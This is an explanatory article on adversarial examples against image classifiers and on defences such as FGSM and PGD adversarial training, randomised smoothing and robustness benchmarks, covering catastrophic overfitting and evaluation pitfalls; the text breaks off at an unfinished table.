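# Adversarial training, unlabelled data and noise injection as defences for machine learning models

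## What are the defences meant to stop, and how is success measured?

Adversarial training, unlabelled data and noise injection are used to defend trained machine learning models against small, deliberate changes to an input that cause wrong answers. Researchers have studied such changes mostly in image classification, where a model may label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog even though people still see a cat.

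A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label (called a logit) from the image's pixel values and returns the label with the highest score. Its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine the scores. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the model assigns the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

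The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that feeds into the loss, how fast the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Training uses the gradient for the parameters to adjust them until the loss is low. An attacker can leave the parameters alone, compute the gradient for the pixels and change the pixels to raise the loss.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, write the attacker's problem in its common form. Given an image x with correct label y, find the change δ that solves

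maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead.

The idea of altering inputs to fool a classifier is older than modern neural networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to papers from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found that gradients provide an effective general method for finding such alterations. Biggio's group studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, and looked for the change that made the classifier most confident in the wrong answer. Szegedy's group looked for the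 smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. They showed that deep image classifiers were easy to manipulate this way and coined the term "adversarial example".

### Threat models and budgets

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. For images, the allowed changes are usually defined by a perturbation budget, the ε above, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

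The most common setting is an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to eight steps. For example, a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The changes usually look like faint mottling, easiest to notice in flat areas such as sky, and the object stays recognisable.

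An ℓ2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. With ε = 0.5, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the attacker can move one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. The first change far exceeds the 8/255 limit. Moving every value by eight steps stays within the 8/255 limit but has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other rules out, so a model that withstands attacks under one may not withstand them under the other.

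*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detection algorithms almost perfectly identify images altered by a standard attack at that size. The argument is fair for attackers who ignore the detector, but weaker for those who know about it. NIST recounts that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods, and later work found detecting adversarial examples to be as hard as classifying them correctly. The budget is best read as a convention that lets researchers compare results, not as an estimate of what real attackers do.

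The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and any defence it uses, and can therefore compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Keeping the parameters secret gives limited protection. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the real one. Researchers therefore test defences mainly in the white-box setting, which is the worst case for the defender.

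Natural corruptions such as blur, sensor noise and bad weather are a separate problem. They often degrade images far more visibly than an 8/255 perturbation does, but nobody chooses them to exploit the model's weaknesses. Accuracy under corruption is an average over these chance changes, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the single worst change within the budget, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Some deliberate attacks, however, resemble ordinary corruption. In one case that NIST describes, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had used no gradients. They had cropped, masked and blurred images, making changes that no small ℓ∞ budget covers.

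### The three defences

At each step, adversarial training alters the training images to fool the current model, typically with several small gradient steps (projected gradient descent, or PGD), and then trains the model to label the altered images correctly.

The second defence adds training data. An ordinary model labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses these images and the original labelled ones.

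Noise injection adds randomness to a network's inputs, internal values or parameters during training, use or both. One version, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which yields a provable guarantee.

In its March 2025 edition, NIST named three approaches as the most promising against this kind of attack: adversarial training, certified techniques such as randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which applies mathematical proof methods to the network itself. Unlabelled data is reasonably left off that list, since it strengthens adversarial training but does little against attacks on its own. NIST noted drawbacks to each approach. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data and takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to generate new attacks throughout training. Smoothing also lowers accuracy,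 and its certificates typically cover only some of the test inputs. Formal verification also requires heavy computation.

Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026) released a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the focus as attacks on agentic systems (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and mitigations for those attacks. Neither the announcement nor the draft's abstract mentions adversarial training, unlabelled data or smoothing, and the 2025 edition remains NIST's latest finished assessment.

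### Scores against attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack alters the images within a stated limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising robust accuracy, and papers now routinely report both measures.

Besides CIFAR-10, two datasets appear often in this work. SVHN consists of small colour images of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View. It comes with more than 500,000 additional images, which makes it convenient for experiments on extra data. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its images are much larger than CIFAR-10's, and the standard ℓ∞ budget is smaller, at 4/255.

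A robust accuracy score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. A weak or badly tuned attack misses adversarial examples, so the score comes out too high. Some defences themselves cause this error by making the model's gradients unhelpful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a failure called gradient masking. The field has a long record of such mistakes. NIST cites a study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

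Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make the test harder to get wrong. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Untargeted Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, climbs the ordinary loss.
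- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss, built from ratios of differences between logits. Scaling up all the logits leaves this loss unchanged, so a model cannot hide behind extreme confidence.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

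The choice of attack makes a visible difference. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 1,000 ImageNet validation images served to score a set of robust classifiers at 4/255, once with 100 steps of PGD and once with AutoAttack. Three of them:

| Network | Clean accuracy | After PGD | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
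| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The Swin-B network classified 791 of the 1,000 images correctly before any attack and 531 after AutoAttack. Another common measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Here it is 260 of 791, or about a third. The WideResNet is 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the XCiT under PGD. AutoAttack lowers the WideResNet's accuracy by a further six points and the XCiT's by only about three, which leaves the XCiT ahead by seven images. A gap of seven images in 1,000 is too small to rank the two models, but the WideResNet no longer has the lead it had under PGD.

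*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It covers more than 120 models, with separate tasks for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the largest task, CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 30 in ImageNet at 4/255. Each entry records clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and whether the model had data beyond the standard training set, so readers can separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more images. The leaderboard admits only classifiers that always return the same output for the same input, which excludes models that add random noise while in use. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit attacks adapted to particular models, because designers can overfit to a fixed test.

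### Proofs, and an audit of the worst cases

Robust accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy a model would keep against a perfect attacker, because there may be a better attack that would lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the same quantity. It is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. Jung and Szyller point out that a single adversarial example inside a certified region refutes the certificate, but would not refute a robust accuracy of 50%, which already allows for failure on half the images.

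Both figures are averages over a test set, and an average does not identify the inputs that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller propose a way to look for them, adapted from privacy research, where auditors plant specially made records, called canaries, in the training data. Their method begins with an ordinary reference model. For each training image they compute the margin m, the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the strongest wrong label, and then estimate how small an attacker could make it:

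s(x) = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

The subtracted term is the budget times the sum of the absolute values in the margin's gradient, which is roughly the largest drop in the margin that an ℓ∞ attacker can cause. The images with the lowest s become canaries, which keep their pixels but have their correct label replaced with the strongest wrong one. The auditors then train a defended model on the altered dataset, check which false labels it has learned, and run 20 steps of PGD on those canaries to see whether a change within the budget brings the original label back.

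The test on CIFAR-10 used 1% of the training images, or 500, as canaries. A network trained with Madry and colleagues' method learned 337 of the false labels, and the attack reversed 307 of those, or 91.10%. Most of the reversals needed no more than half the budget. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.82% of the images it had classified correctly. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises predictions which change under attack, the reversal rate was 64.29%.

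A canary carries a false label among correctly labelled images of its true class, so an attack that restores the true label pushes in the same direction as nearly everything else the model has learned. In one of Jung and Szyller's controls, which used TRADES and randomly picked canaries, the attack still reversed 53.91% of the learned labels, against an ordinary success rate of 39.20%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the false label itself and not from finding weak images. The contrast between the two defences is also smaller than it looks. The model trained with TRADES learned 490 of its 500 false labels and the attack reversed 315 of them, almost the same number as the 307 under Madry's method. Jung and Szyller make no claim about the average input.

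The audit's results for certified defences were less dramatic. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius, the distance within which the proof holds, was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. A second certified method, CROWN-IBP, had a similar gap. No attack changed an answer inside a certified radius under either method, although the radius was zero for about 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries, so the proof covered only the image itself.

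## How did training on adversarial examples begin, and why was one gradient step not enough?

In 2013, Szegedy's group trained a network on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples. The idea went little further at the time because their search for each adversarial example was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a way to make one with a single gradient calculation. The method came out of their argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too close to linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

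### The linear explanation

Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the input values, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Adding a change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the largest increase comes from moving every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(w), which gives w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd

Here m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of input values. The budget limits each value separately, so it stays the same for larger images. The shift in the score, however, grows in proportion to d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. If m is 0.05, the score moves by 4.8. In a simple two-class model, that cuts the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 7%.

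Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered images wrong at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

Deep networks are not linear, but many of their standard components behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers choose components that are easy to train. For a small change, the loss is therefore roughly

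L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇L(x, y)

where ∇L is the gradient for the pixels. Only the last term depends on δ, and it has the same form as w·δ above. The best change within the budget is therefore

δ = ε sign(∇L(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model and an approximation of it for any other model.

The approximation worked well enough to fool deep networks, which was the main evidence for the linear view. At ε = 0.25, an MNIST network built from maxout units (each returns the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On the linear view, networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights, which helps to explain why images made to fool one network often fool another. When the maxout network and a purely linear classifier both got an image wrong,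 they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a strongly nonlinear classifier agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

### Training against FGSM

A cheap attack made it practical to produce new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images:

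α L(x, y) + (1 − α) L(x + ε sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 and recalculated the attack as the network changed. The effect is easiest to see in a linear two-class model with labels y = ±1, where the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The worst change lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁, so the loss on attacked inputs becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

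The model has to classify each example correctly by a margin of at least ε‖w‖₁, which favours small weights. Ordinary weight penalties do too, but they apply however well the model is doing, whereas the effect of adversarial training fades once an example has a comfortable margin.

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it above 86%. Error on unaltered images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On the same unaltered images, a larger network's error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it.

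Even against FGSM, the trained network still misclassified more than one in six attacked images, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. The reported tests used only one-step attacks, so they did not show how well the network would resist an attacker who takes several steps.

Because the attack depends on the network's own gradient, training can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust. An early sign of this came when Goodfellow and colleagues applied the perturbations to hidden layers instead of the input. Some networks learned very large hidden values, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect.

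### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step training to Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions and varied the budget from image to image. Their main attack took one step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. At a budget of 16/255, training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. But when the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely label, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

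A network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, getting 88.7% right under FGSM at 8/255 and 76.6% right without an attack. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that do not need the correct label, or attacks with many steps. They advised against testing robustness with FGSM and suggested using the network's own prediction instead of the correct label to compute the gradient.

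That remedy may not be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. In some of these tests, a small step along the gradient lowered the loss instead of raising it. Such a step helps the network whether or not it carries information about the label, which suggests a problem with the gradient itself.

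### How a model learns to weaken the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how the gradient becomes misleading. One-step training minimises the loss at the single point that FGSM finds. A flexible network can make that loss small either by resisting every change within the budget or by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction. In the second case, FGSM finds a harmless point while harmful points remain elsewhere within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and the training objective favours it because it keeps the training loss low.

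The Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained showed these symptoms. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions.

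Tramèr and colleagues then built a one-step attack that avoids the sharp curvature of the loss near the image. It uses half the perturbation budget on a random step away from the image, computes the gradient there, and uses the rest on a gradient step. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after one-step training |
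|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adding the random step to the attack overcame most of the apparent protection. Against the trained network, starting with a random step even worked better than starting with a gradient step. An attack computed on Inception v4 also fooled the trained network more often than the same attack computed on the trained network itself, although knowing a network's gradients should help an attacker. The random step strengthened the attack on the ordinary network too, which suggests that even undefended networks are less linear close to an image than Goodfellow and colleagues' account implies.

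Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified more than 90% of images correctly under the new attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the attacks using other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken them. This cut the highest error of a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, from 34.5% to 27.0% under attacks transferred from unseen networks. It did not protect against multi-step or random-step attacks by someone with full access to the network.

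### One step with a better random start

By 2018 the reliable alternative was training with PGD, whose extra gradient steps make it several times as costly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, went back to one step and changed where it begins. For each training image, their method

1. draws a random change, with every value anywhere between −ε and ε;
2. adds a gradient-sign step of size 1.25ε, computed at that random point;
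3. cuts any value outside the range back to ±ε, and trains on the result.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Adding a random start raised accuracy to 44.01% with a step of ε and 46.06% with the longer step. Tramèr and colleagues' random step had moved every pixel up or down by the same amount, and Wong and colleagues thought this narrower range of changes might explain the earlier failure.

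Wong and colleagues' one-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.34 minutes on one graphics card. Madry and colleagues' original seven-step training took about 83 hours on the same hardware, but most of that gap came from other changes. Wong and colleagues also used lower-precision arithmetic and a schedule that raises and then lowers the learning rate, which allows far fewer epochs (passes through the training data). With the same improvements, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.49 minutes, so using a single step made training less than three times faster. Given 69 minutes, seven-step training reached 50.69%, more than four points above the best one-step result. Wong and colleagues' claim that the two are equally effective is therefore too strong for CIFAR-10, though the time saved by one-step training was worth the lower accuracy.

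The method was also fragile. Lengthening the step to 2ε brought accuracy under PGD back to 0.00%. Other training choices, such as the number of epochs, could cause the same sudden failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They suggested checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it drops. With this early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

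### What happens in the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. They measured how nearly this holds by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image no longer carried useful information about its surroundings.

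The collapse occurred even in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters that caused the collapse.

Their account also explains why random starts help. Wong and colleagues had credited the variety of the changes, but multi-step training restricted to changes of exactly ±ε worked as well as ordinary multi-step training (50.64% against 50.48%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed instead that a random start followed by a step of size α shortens the average change. Its Euclidean length is at most

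√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

on average, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. With α = 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, this is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did indeed reach 45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start. The random start only postponed the problem: it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy was 0%.

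Later papers offer other explanations for the collapse. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes it to tiny, unstable gradient values, which the sign function turns into full-sized pixel changes. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to a weak attack, and reports that it also happens with a one-step attack other than FGSM. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, though this loss could equally be a cause or a result of the collapse.

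*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen label. In one-step training, the pattern comes from the attack's own perturbations, which come to contain something that marks the class, much as in label leaking. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on whatever the perturbations for one class have in common. At a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.76% with it. This is good evidence that the shared pattern contributes to the collapse, though it does not explain why the collapse is so sudden.

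Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training does not correct catastrophic overfitting. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two saves, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged network to the collapsed one. Robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so minimising it put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

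### Cures and their results

Many fixes try to keep the one-step attack effective throughout training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradient's direction changes between an image and a random nearby point. It prevented collapse in their tests, even with perturbations as large as 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding random noise to training images also makes the network more locally linear, while three common augmentations that blend or cut out parts of images do not. *SORA* (2026) lists other types of fix, including step sizes that adapt during training.

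GradAlign can prevent collapse in some settings, but when Zhao and colleagues ran it three times at 16/255, every run collapsed. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain some weights far larger than is typical for their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three of their random-start runs stable, with 15.70% final accuracy under AutoAttack. One epoch of training on unaltered images could repair a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return.

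Pan starts with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan proposes resetting the network to its averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls eight points below its best. Half the method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. However, three of those four never triggered a reset, so only one tested it directly. Pan calculates that a true collapse rate as high as 53% would be consistent with four successes. Timing also matters, because with a threshold of ten points, the run that needed a reset got it an epoch too late and ended at 7.94%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift as well.

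*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods under the same conditions, with a ResNet-18 network, 100 epochs and no extra data. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, along with Pan's later result under the same protocol. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs across a whole batch, and LIET tries to remove label information from the attack.

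| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

The best one-step methods now come within half a point of multi-step training in about half the time or less. Pan and Yao's comparison makes methods that collapse look better than they are, because it uses the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM's 37.28%, for example, is its accuracy before the collapse. Even with this selection, random-start results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

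A method that does well on CIFAR-10 can do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, NuAT reached 14.41%, against 26.90% for multi-step training with weight averaging. LIET reached 26.64%, and Pan's method reached 27.15% after Pan retuned its penalties for the new dataset.

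## What does multi-step adversarial training do?

One-step training fails when a network lowers its loss by misleading the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by defining what a robust network should achieve, and only then looked for an attack strong enough to train one. Their objective is

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

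Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and the average is over the images and labels the network may encounter. In the inner problem, the attacker takes the parameters as fixed and looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training. Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this kind since Abraham Wald's work in 1939.

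An exact solution to the inner problem could guarantee that no allowed change to an image alters the network's answer. With the usual loss, −log p, a value below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so the guarantee holds if the maximum loss for that image is below log 2. But the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack that follows the gradient uphill may stop at one that is not the highest.

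### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. For each batch of training images, the method

1. adds a random change to each image, with every value anywhere between −ε and ε;
2. computes the pixel gradient at the altered image and moves every value by a small step α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative;
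3. returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest value inside it (the projection);
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times;
5. computes the parameter gradient at the final altered images and uses it to update the network.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection and ∇L is the gradient for the pixels. The important difference from FGSM is that each step computes a new gradient at the current altered image xₜ.

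On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose one colour value starts at 128, with an allowed range of 120 to 136, and the random start puts it at 133. Three steps might then go like this:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | + | 137 | 136 |
| 3 | − | 134 | 134 |

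The sign can change at the third step because the best direction for one value depends on the other 3,071, which have also moved. FGSM would have pushed this value to one end of its range and left it there. Seven steps of two units can move a value 14 units, almost the full width of the range, so a poor random start does little harm.

Each parameter update needs eight gradient calculations, seven for the attack and one for the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times for the same batch, since every image gets a new random start each time it appears in training.

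### Does PGD find the worst change?

To find out how often PGD stops at a low peak, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered and had no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose final losses were much lower.

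The runs found different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So each image had many different adversarial examples, and they were about equally bad for the model.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. They compared this to cryptography, where designers only require a system to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

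The experiment is strong evidence that restarting PGD gains little. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because all 100,000 runs used the same rule to maximise the same loss and could all have missed the same higher peaks. Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated peaks of this kind might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them.

### Why train on the attacked image?

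Step 5 of the algorithm treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst attack depends on the parameters that the step is about to change. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result about functions defined as a maximum. Write the robust loss for one image as

φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all allowed δ

If exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum, the theorem gives

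∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are for the parameters. The reason is that δ* is already the best attack. After a tiny change to the parameters, the attacker could adjust δ* a little, but the gain from doing so would be negligible next to the direct effect of the new parameters.

The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters and that the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither assumption holds for a real network. Common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds local peaks, which may not be the highest. They argued, correctly, that a step based on a local peak still reduces the loss at that adversarial example, but the step may do nothing about a worse example elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers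 for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that an attack short of the maximum can produce a zero gradient, which stops training.

A more serious problem arises when several attacks tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any one of them still gives a step that lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. With ties, the theorem says that the robust loss changes in a direction h at the rate

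φ′(θ; h) = max of h·∇L(θ, x + δ, y), over all the tied attacks δ

The original proof showed that the robust loss rises along the gradient of any tied attack, but this does not imply that the loss falls in the opposite direction. For example, a model with two parameters might have two tied attacks whose parameter gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A step against the first gradient with learning rate η lowers the loss on the first attack by 10η but raises it on the second by 8η, so the worst-case loss goes up whatever the learning rate. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

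Exact ties may be rare, but the experiment with 100,000 restarts found many distant peaks of nearly equal height, which is close to the counterexample. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed a method that uses several attacks per image to find a better direction. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. However, standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common component that rescales a layer's values), and Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain why.

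Theory also gives no general guarantee that the process converges, so the case for PGD training rests on its empirical results. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although a unique robust solution exists.

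### Larger networks and the first results

Separating regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to need more capacity. On MNIST, they trained a series of networks, starting with a very small one and doubling the size each time. After PGD training, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

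On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | After FGSM | After 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
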